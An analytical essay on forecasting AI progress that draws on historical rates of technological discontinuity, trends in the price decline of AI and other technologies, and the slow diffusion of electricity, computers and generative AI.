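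Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they also made explosions cheaper, but its cost estimates were very uncertain.

Measures that people compete over may also improve more smoothly. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, and the record rose in small steps. AI Impacts treats this as weak evidence that jumps are more likely where people pay less attention. If so, that is a reason to expect fewer jumps in AI now that so many companies are working on it. The atomic bomb is a counterexample, since it was a sudden jump even though the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money.

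The project studied two trends in AI and found no jump of more than ten years in either. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in labelling images up to the 2012 result that Brooks uses as a start date for AI. The image data went back only two years before that result, so they are a poor test.

Progress often sped up after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but it fits Korzekwa's finding that a technology often improves quickly after its first version. If the pattern holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should also expect faster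 progress afterwards.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Estimating how common jumps are requires a list of technologies chosen without regard to whether they had jumps. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of technology histories, including ceramics, condoms, radar and roller coasters. He judged whether each had ever had a discontinuity, mostly by reading its Wikipedia article.

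His answer was yes for 19 of the technologies, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He rated 12 of the jumps as "big", or 24% of the sample, including those in aviation, aluminium, radio, rockets and spaceflight, and the transistor. He thought photography had probably never had a discontinuity.

This method let Sempere include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out for lack of good performance data. But he judged which jumps were "big" by impression rather than by measuring them in years, and he warned that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. To make his figure comparable with AI Impacts' results, he assumed that about a third of his big jumps would prove large and robust if someone measured them properly. That gives 4 technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

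A researcher from AI Impacts replied that this seemed reasonable but might be too high. The researcher described how the group had narrowed down its cases:

1. It started, in principle, with all technologies.
2. It considered those that somebody had suggested as possible discontinuities.
3. It kept those that still looked promising after brief research.
4. It collected data on these and looked for jumps of more than ten years.
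5. It picked out the jumps that were large and robust.

The 32% is the share of promising cases that turned out to have a large and robust jump. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would have looked promising. Multiplying them gives 0.24 × 0.32 = 0.077, or about 8%, so Sempere's adjustment was sound if both figures are about right.

The researcher then checked the 32% against the eight of Sempere's 50 technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausibly having a big jump, and three of those seven (43%) had a large and robust one, which suggests that 32% is too low. But some of the Wikipedia categories are very broad. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, and a jump in any one of them would count as a jump for the whole category. The rate for a single technology could therefore be much lower.

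Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to conclude much. If the true rate were 32%, finding exactly two jumps among eight would be about as likely as finding three. He also divided his sample into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each (5 of 21 broad categories and 7 of 29 narrow ones). That is some evidence against the researcher's point, but with so few cases, a real difference could easily go undetected.

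AI is arguably one of the broad categories, which would make a jump somewhere in the field more likely. But the researcher pointed out that most such jumps might not matter much. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would worry people less than one in predicting geopolitics.

### Technologies that never jumped

Sempere also estimated how likely a jump is in any one year. For each technology with a big jump, he counted the years from its beginning, or from 1750 if it was older, until the jump. He left out printing, whose jump came around 1450. For the other eleven technologies, the counts were 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. The average is 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1.1% a year.

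This rate leaves out the 38 technologies that had no big jump. Each of them could have jumped in any year of its history but did not, and those years count as evidence too. It is the same censoring problem as with self-driving cars. If the chance of a jump is the same every year, the best estimate is

yearly rate = number of jumps / total years in which a first jump could have happened

If each of the 38 technologies has existed for 150 years, they add 5,700 years without a jump, and the rate falls to 11 / 6,669, or about 0.16% a year. But 150 years is too low, because the start dates in Sempere's database give an average of about 225 years up to 2020, again counting from 1750 for older technologies.

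| Technologies counted | Jumps | Total years | Yearly rate | Chance of a jump within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven that jumped | 11 | 969 | 1.1% | 11% |
| Those plus 38 others, at 150 years each | 11 | 6,669 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Those plus 38 others, at about 225 years each | 11 | About 9,500 | 0.12% | 1.1% |

Sempere accounted for the other 38. He gave a rate of 1% a year for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1% a year (10% of 1%) for a technology chosen without knowing whether it will jump. Only the lower rate is suitable for AI, unless the forecaster already has a reason to expect a jump.

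His 0.1% is close to the table's lower figures, but it covers only large and robust jumps, while the table counts every jump he rated as big. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, the table's rates would fall to about 0.04% or 0.05%. AI Impacts' own 0.1% is an average of the rates for each trend. When the group pooled all the years it had studied, the rate of discontinuities was about 0.02%, largely because some trends include thousands of early years with very little data.

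The chance of a jump probably isn't the same every year, either. Of the 12 technologies, only printing had its first big jump before 1850. But counting only from 1850 raises the rate to just 0.17%, because most of the technologies that never jumped are from before 1850.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some point, and 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He said he hadn't done this in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, may have been a discontinuity. Other researchers disagreed, because GPT-3 predicted text about as well as the trend from earlier models implied. But it was ten times the size of the largest previous language model, which had appeared months before. As with the telegraph, people could agree on the facts about GPT-3 but disagree about whether it was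 a jump, because they had different measures in mind.

Even a correct rate of sudden jumps would cover jumps at any point in a technology's history. A jump that takes AI from well below human ability to well above it would have to happen at one particular stage, which is less likely than a jump at some point in that history.

### Smooth charts and sudden effects

Gwern objected that dividing progress into smooth and sudden is nearly useless for judging risk, because with enough archival research someone can find a measure on which almost any development looks continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but that was little help to people who had not been watching it. Gwern proposed asking instead whether the effects were sudden for other large groups, given how quickly they could understand what was happening and respond. By that test, European ships were a sudden development for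 the Aztecs, even though the ships had improved gradually.

Sempere replied that he had not been explaining jumps away. He counted radar as a big jump even though engineers improved it gradually over several versions during the Second World War. German submarines became much less effective after the Allies deployed it.

AI Impacts' own cases give Gwern's objection some support. By one calculation, the *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of the previous trend, but it had little effect on shipping, and its first American voyage brought in $120,000 when its owners had expected $700,000. The printing press had far larger effects, but AI Impacts didn't class it as a robust discontinuity. Growth in book production did clearly speed up, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

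Gwern's question is harder to answer with historical data, because it requires knowing how fast each group could react. Suppose, for example, that an AI system's performance on some measure doubles every four months and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. Performance would rise 64-fold in that time without any discontinuity.

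## Rates of improvement in price and performance

In most technologies, the cost of a product usually falls a little each year rather than in sudden jumps. A forecaster can extend this trend using a record of past costs, without knowing when the product was invented. The two usual rules for doing so are Moore's law and Wright's law.

### Time or production

Moore's law was originally about transistors on a chip. In its general form, the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

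cost after t years = cost now × e^(−rt)

Here r is the yearly rate of decline on a logarithmic scale. The yearly fall is 1 − e^(−r), so a rate of 0.10 is a fall of about 9.5% a year. Logarithmic rates are better for comparing technologies, because percentages bunch together as they approach 100. For example, 90% is only twice 45%, but a price that falls 90% a year drops to a tenth in one year, while one that falls 45% a year takes almost four years to drop that far.

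Wright's law comes from a 1936 paper by Theodore Wright on the cost of aeroplanes. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains, Wright thought labour costs fell as workers gained experience and got better tools. He looked only at improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. His rule is

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is the total number of units ever made, and a and b are constants. Every doubling of Q cuts the cost by the same percentage. If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling cuts it by 20%.

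Under Moore's law, cost falls as the years pass, while under Wright's law it falls only if people keep making more. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. If b is 0.32 and total production grows by 40% a year, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about 10% every year, just as Moore's law would. The forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If it slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict a yearly fall of 3%, and Moore's law would still predict 10%.

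### How well the rules forecast

Researchers can test a forecasting rule by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues used this method to compare several rules. According to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they found that Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was "not far behind".

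In the hindcasts in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Moore's law and experience curves nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. A forecaster who has prices but no production figures therefore loses little accuracy by using Moore's law.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked with data very close to Nagy's but changed the statistical model. Nagy's team had treated each price as a point scattered around a fixed trend line. Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

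log cost this year = log cost last year − r + random shock

The two models give different forecasts after an unusual year. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of solar panels 30% above its trend. A forecaster using a fixed line expects the price to return to that line. A forecaster using a random walk expects the usual yearly fall to resume from the higher price, so the forecast stays 30% above the old trend. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

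"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tests a model in which a technology's cost falls at a steady average rate, with random variation from year to year. It uses the 53 technologies, from a set of 66, whose costs had clearly been falling. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals, and the others include transistors, solar panels, Danish wind turbines and Japanese beer. The paper makes 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with distance much as the model predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version, because years of fast improvement tended to follow one another. Beyond about 11 years, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, but few of the records are long enough to test that.

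The 53 rates also give a base rate for how fast technologies get cheaper. The median is about 0.07, or 7% a year. Only five technologies had a rate above 0.12: DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, computer memory and laser diodes. Someone who knew only that a new product was one of the 53 should have expected a modest decline in its price.

Farmer and Lafond made one real forecast, for solar panels, using data up to 2013. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, and estimated a roughly 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

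### Why short records give wide forecasts

The most useful result for AI is a formula for how uncertain a forecast should be. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of periods ahead, m is the number of past changes in the record, and K is the typical size of a shock. In the last bracket, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. An error in the rate adds to the forecast error in every future period, so the τ²/m term dominates in long forecasts from short records. The middle factor accounts for the need to estimate K, and is close to 1 unless m is small.

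Take a forecast of 20 quarters, or five years, from either 12 or 100 quarterly changes.

| | 12 past quarters | 100 past quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks (τ) | 20 | 20 |
| Misjudged rate (τ²/m) | 33.3 | 4 |
| Sum | 53.3 | 24 |
| Sum after the correction for small m | 65.2 | 24.5 |
| Typical error, as a multiple of K | 8.1 | 4.9 |

With 12 quarters of data, more than half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true rate, but with 100 quarters, only a sixth does. More data can't remove the rest, because it comes from shocks that haven't happened yet.

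The formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant. Farmer and Lafond have some evidence for this, since their forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 they tried. If rates had been changing quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

### The price of AI

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), which measures the cost of using AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023. At that rate, it falls by about 92% a year, or 13-fold (0.53⁴ = 0.079).

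Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The price fell 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above the average rate of decline.

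A result based on a single example also depends on the date chosen. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026), so using the price from before the cut instead of after it would change the result fivefold. OpenAI attributed the cut to running the model more efficiently.

Roodman and Bye put AI's pace at four times that of DNA sequencing, six times that of compute (the cost of a given amount of computation), 18 times that of lithium batteries, and 54 times that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates. If they were ratios of how many times cheaper each technology gets in a year, AI's 13-fold fall would imply a factor of 13/18, or 0.72, for batteries, meaning that batteries got more expensive. Comparing yearly percentages doesn't work well either. AI's 92% fall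 would imply a 23% fall for DNA sequencing, which fell much faster than that in Farmer and Lafond's data.

On a logarithmic scale, a 13-fold yearly fall is a rate of 2.56, and dividing it by each multiple gives the following.

| Technology | AI's pace as a multiple | Implied yearly rate | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 1 | 2.56 | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
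| Compute | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity, to 1973 | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

Farmer and Lafond's estimates allow a partial check of the table. They estimate that the price of computer memory fell at a rate of 0.45, close to the table's figure for compute. But their rate for DNA sequencing is 0.84, which would make AI about three times as fast, not four. Their DNA data cover only 13 years, and the yearly changes varied so much that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.4. AI's estimated rate is above that range.

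If AI's price kept falling 13-fold a year for five years, the cost of reaching a fixed score would fall by a factor of about 370,000. The study's benchmark record covers about 12 quarters, so the earlier calculation applies. The size of the shocks to AI's price, K, is unknown, but a value of 0.3 a quarter would make that price steadier than the price of DNA sequencing. Assuming that value, the model's 95% range runs from a 3,000-fold fall to a 46-million-fold fall. With 100 quarters of data, the range would be 20,000-fold to 7-million-fold.

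### Young and old technologies

The electricity comparison compares AI's first few years with a hundred years of electricity, and prices often fall fastest early on. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, solar panels became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, after inflation. Their price fell by only about 10% a year from 1980, so it must have fallen by about 17% a year before then. That is still far slower than AI's pace, but a comparison that used only solar's later decades would exaggerate the difference.

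The decline in AI prices is slowing in this way. Roodman and Bye report that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches it. Two years later, the cost falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They call this half as fast, which is true of the percentages, but it is about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale. The later rate is still 2.4 times that of DNA sequencing and over 30 times that of electricity.

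Nobody knows whether the slowdown continues after two years. If the rate kept shrinking by the same proportion, then within four years of a model first reaching a given score, the cost of that score would be falling more slowly than the cost of DNA sequencing, and within nine years, more slowly than the cost of electricity. The total fall over the first five years would be about 2,300-fold instead of 370,000-fold. That is below the 95% range above, because the random-walk model allows for error in the estimated rate but not for a steady decline in the rate.

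Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins, and forecasters shouldn't expect that part to continue.

### What a benchmark score buys

A kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1973 could do the same work as one in 1900. Farmer and Lafond therefore treat electricity as an unusually easy case, and contrast it with television sets, which improved so much that a price per set means little. Benchmark scores are more like television sets, because two models can both get 75% on a science test while one is much more useful in an office.

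Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market, and they think their figures are reasonably representative but not exact. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports two more of Epoch's warnings, that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks and that three years of data cannot establish every trend precisely.

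Training for a test can distort a price index even if it hardly changes how models rank. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it changed the index's yearly rate, which was 0.73, by 0.49.

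At that rate of 0.73, prices fall about 52% a year, much more slowly than Epoch's 92%. AI would then be only slightly ahead of DNA sequencing. The two estimates differ partly because the studies measured different prices. Epoch followed the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the prices of models across the market, adjusted for quality. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell at a rate of only 0.10.

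Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and newer "reasoning" models produce so many more tokens per task that the extra tokens cancel out the lower price of each one. Epoch's method counts those tokens but assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest adequate model, and 爱范儿 points out that they don't.

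Prices may also have fallen because investors are covering part of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the summary, suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. But a subsidy would speed up the decline only if it covered a growing share of the cost. If companies charged the full cost at the start of the three years and half the cost at the end, the true fall would be about 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold. If they charged a tenth of the cost at the end, it would be 6-fold. A growing subsidy could therefore explain a good deal of the fall, but it would have to be enormous to explain most of it.

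### A slower estimate

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much of the decline is technical. It combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and found that, among the models with the best performance for their price, the cost of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is between 63% and 90% of Epoch's rate, so AI prices would still be falling at least 2.5 times as fast as the table's rate for DNA sequencing.

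Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so they have little room to charge a premium. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they attributed the remaining improvement, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. This estimate is indirect because it assumes that competition keeps prices close to costs, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is cheap only because investors subsidise it.

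The estimated rate of price decline depended more on the score chosen than on the study. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An earlier estimate cited in the same paper ranges from 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. For a set of programming problems, the data covered just 19 models and were consistent with no fall in prices.

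They also point out that their data begin too late to show the technology's first stage. Epoch's record starts earlier, which may explain part of the difference between 13-fold and their 5- to 10-fold. A single yearly rate for AI therefore depends on when the measuring starts, even when it comes from a price curve.

### Products with no price record

Cost databases leave out most failed technologies. Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because someone had published data on them, and people rarely publish long price records for products that companies stopped selling after a few years. This is another example of survivorship bias, and it makes falling costs look more typical than they are.

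Suppose companies launch 100 products. Sixty get 10% cheaper every year and stay on the market. The other forty never get cheaper, and their makers give up on them. A researcher who later collects long price records will find only the 60 surviving products, with an average decline of 10% a year. A forecaster on launch day, who doesn't know which products will survive, should expect an average decline of 6% a year.

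Forecasters can miss technologies that stay in use without getting cheaper. Nuclear power and solar panels both appeared in the 1950s. Over the periods Farmer and Lafond compare, solar became thousands of times cheaper, while nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and maize. Putting all 13 back lowers the median price decline only from about 7% a year to 6%. But products that left no records can't be added, so the size of the remaining bias is unknown.

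Removing the 13 made sense for testing forecasts about technologies already known to be improving, a group that includes AI. But the results would be a poor guide to whether an untried technology will ever start getting cheaper.

Epoch's comparison also uses technologies that people remember partly because they became cheap. AI's lead is more impressive because these technologies include some of the fastest known cases, but it does not show that AI will keep improving for as long as they did.

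### Cheaper abilities and new ones

A price curve is most useful when an AI system can already do a job but costs too much. Suppose a system can do a task for $1,000 and customers would buy it at $1. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would reach $1 in about 2.7 years. At 5-fold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, it would take about 4.3 years. If the price began by falling 75-fold a year and then slowed as described above, it would take about 3.4 years. In this example, very different rates lead to fairly similar dates.

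The same method cannot predict when a system will first gain a new ability. A benchmark score has no price until some model reaches it, so before then there is no trend to extend, even if the price of easier scores is falling quickly. Cheaper computation can indirectly help produce a new ability by letting researchers run more experiments or letting a model work on a problem for longer. But to predict a date from falling computation prices, a forecaster would have to know how much computation the ability needs, which a price curve doesn't show.

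In Gundlach and colleagues' data, achieving a fixed score became many times cheaper, while the cost of running a whole benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose because developers used larger models and longer reasoning to get higher scores. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sums up the trend as "Smarter and cheaper". Both parts are true, but "cheaper" applies to last year's level of intelligence.

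Transformative AI probably requires both abilities that today's systems lack and lower prices for the abilities they already have. Even low prices would not guarantee quick effects. Factories, for example, took decades to make good use of cheap electricity.

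## Adoption data and the gap between invention and use

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the United States in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, but manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until the 1920s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David made the earlier delay famous by pointing out, in *Computer and Dynamo*, that the same had been true of the dynamo, or electric generator, in 1900. The parallel suggested that computers might also need more time to raise productivity.

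### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beside them. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped.

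Factory owners electrified this system in three main ways:

1. Electric line shaft drive, from the 1880s. A motor took over from the steam engine, and the shafts and belts stayed where they were.
2. Group drive, from the 1890s. Each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run while another stood idle.
3. Unit drive, which a few firms tried before 1900 and many adopted in the 1920s. Every machine had its own motor, and the overhead shafts disappeared.

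The obvious benefit, lower energy use, saved factories little money. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20–25%, but energy was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product. Even at 3%, saving a quarter of the fuel lowered total costs by 0.75%.

The larger benefit came from moving the machines. With no shafts overhead, a manufacturer could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A 25% rise would cut the cost of space, machinery and labour per product by a fifth. The reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to switch and were pleased with the result, so a typical factory may have gained less.

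Engineers therefore knew about the main advantage some twenty years before most factories had it. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Power companies' prices also stayed high until about 1914–17, and unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

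| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory power |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by about 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919, and by 5.3% a year over the next decade. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories were switching to electric motors, but labor had also become more expensive. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker. David and Wright think the two changes reinforced each other, so the surge overstates the effect of electric motors alone.

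The delay was shorter in other countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan borrowed the technology from abroad, and by 1930 its factories used electric power more widely than American ones. Many small Japanese workshops had never been able to afford steam power, so they had no steam equipment to replace and went straight from hand looms to electric ones.

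### Why the gains come late

Some arithmetic helps to explain why a technology can spread for decades before it affects productivity. Suppose a new method cuts costs by 20%. It spreads along an S-shaped curve, and its share of production, s, begins by growing 20% a year. Then

yearly productivity growth = 0.2 × 0.2 × s × (1 − s) / (1 − 0.2 × s)

When the new method accounts for 5% of production, it adds about 0.2% a year to productivity. At 50% it adds 1.1% a year, and its contribution peaks at a share of about 53%. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, makes the general point that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after its share passes 50%.

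Around 1990, David used the history of the dynamo to argue that it was too early to be disappointed with computers. He did not think this history allowed anyone to predict when a surge would come, or even that one would come, because that depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make. People often cite him as if he had shown that new technologies take forty years, but he rejected that use of his work.

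### Forty-five years to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) gave an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39 years, so the lags varied widely. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of that variation, and differences between countries accounted for 18%.

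They estimated most of these lags indirectly. In their model, the curve of a technology's use over time bends most sharply soon after the technology arrives, so they could estimate how long ago it arrived in a country from how much that country's curve bends. The method gave precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data.

The 45-year figure is the average time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, which may be long before most people there have it. The average includes many poor countries, which waited much longer than the inventor's own country. So someone who expects AI to be capable of most office work in 2030 can't estimate when it will affect the American economy by adding 45 years.

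*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this research to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. It also estimated how heavily developing countries use each technology once they have it, compared with rich ones.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Use in developing countries, relative to rich ones |
|---|---|---|---|
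| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Lags have shortened by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. Part of this fall is again due to censoring. For example, the 4G data end in 2023, so no country in them can have waited more than 14 years. But censoring can't explain the fall among older inventions. Long waits for cars have had well over a century to appear in the data, yet half the countries with usable estimates had cars within 34 years. The equivalent figure for mechanised spinning, invented in 1779, is 140 years. Comin and Hobijn also found that the acceleration began long before digital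 technology.

Some of the lags depend heavily on the invention date. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but Americans could buy electric cars in the 1890s, and counting from then would raise the lag from 37 years to about 115. The 4G figures measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The study also leaves out technologies that never became widespread in both rich and poor countries.

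The last column of the table reflects a separate finding. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them. For AI, the amount of use is probably the more useful measure. In most countries, anyone with an internet connection could try a chatbot within months of its release, so its arrival lag is close to zero, which is almost no help in estimating how much work people do with it.

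### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that change will be slow, and distinguishes four processes. Researchers develop methods, such as large language models, and companies turn these methods into applications. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use an application. Diffusion is the wider spread of use, which may also require new kinds of organisation, new habits and new laws. The speed of each process is limited separately, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

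Their evidence is strongest in areas where mistakes can have serious consequences. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions by predicting what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex system, Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

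They also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice and correction, but their development has taken more than two decades because companies could not safely put many cars on the road until the previous version had performed well. Using AI in offices is less dangerous, but much of what office staff know has never been written down, so each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI.

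Brooks, in his August 2026 essay, has four time scales of his own:

- New research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.
- Hype can spread from a few specialists to the business press very quickly, and usually dies down.
- Software typically takes 20 years or more to go from a well-engineered product to mass adoption, and hardware takes longer.
- Reshaping an economy has taken over 50 years of continuous deployment at scale every time, with examples from domesticated animals to electricity in the home and container shipping.

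When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that this was the old mistake of believing that this time is different. The cross-country data support the reader on how soon technologies arrive. The 50-year figure is harder to check because Brooks doesn't date the start or end of his examples. Electrification took less than 50 years in factories, where it is better documented than in homes. Productivity surged between 36 and 46 years after the first factory motor, and the surge began only about 20 years after motors reached 5% of factory power, a reasonable date for the start of deployment at scale.

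The historian David Edgerton objects to dating technologies by their invention. His book *The Shock of the Old* (2006) argues for histories of the things people actually used, many of which were old at the time. The German army of the Second World War, though famous for its tanks, relied heavily on horses. Devine mentions a similar case in American industry, a shoe factory in Maine that was still turning overhead shafts with an electric motor in 1962, some forty years after unit drive began to spread widely. A forecaster who took Edgerton's advice would pay less attention to the release dates of AI models and more to how many hours of work people do with them.

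### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Surveys provide the best evidence that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, nearly 40% had used generative AI. The researchers put adoption of the internet at 20% after two years, and of the personal computer at 20% after three, the earliest point they could measure (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

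In an earlier version of the study, the three economists found that workers had taken up generative AI about as fast as the PC. In the journal version, they put overall use at 45% in late 2024 and found that AI had spread faster than the PC at work, and by a wider margin overall.

These comparisons start from the first mass-market product: ChatGPT in 2022, the IBM PC in 1981 and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. We could instead start from an earlier technical milestone, using the 2017 transformer design for AI and Fink and colleagues' invention dates for the PC and the internet.

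| Clock starts | Generative AI reaches 45% | PC reaches 20% | Internet reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Earlier technical milestone | 7 years | 11 years | 14 years |

AI leads in both rows. It falls behind only if the comparison mixes the two kinds of start date. Internet use in the United States passed 40% by about 2001, six years after 1995. Measured from the image-labelling result of 2012, AI use took twelve years to reach that level, twice as long.

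The definition of use makes a larger difference. The figures below are from the journal version and describe the United States in late 2024.

| What counts as use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Any use, at work or at home | 45% of people aged 18–64 |
| Use for work in the previous week | 27% of workers |
| Use on every workday | 10% of workers |
| Work done with AI's help | 1–7% of all work hours |
| Time that users say AI saved | 1.4% of all work hours |

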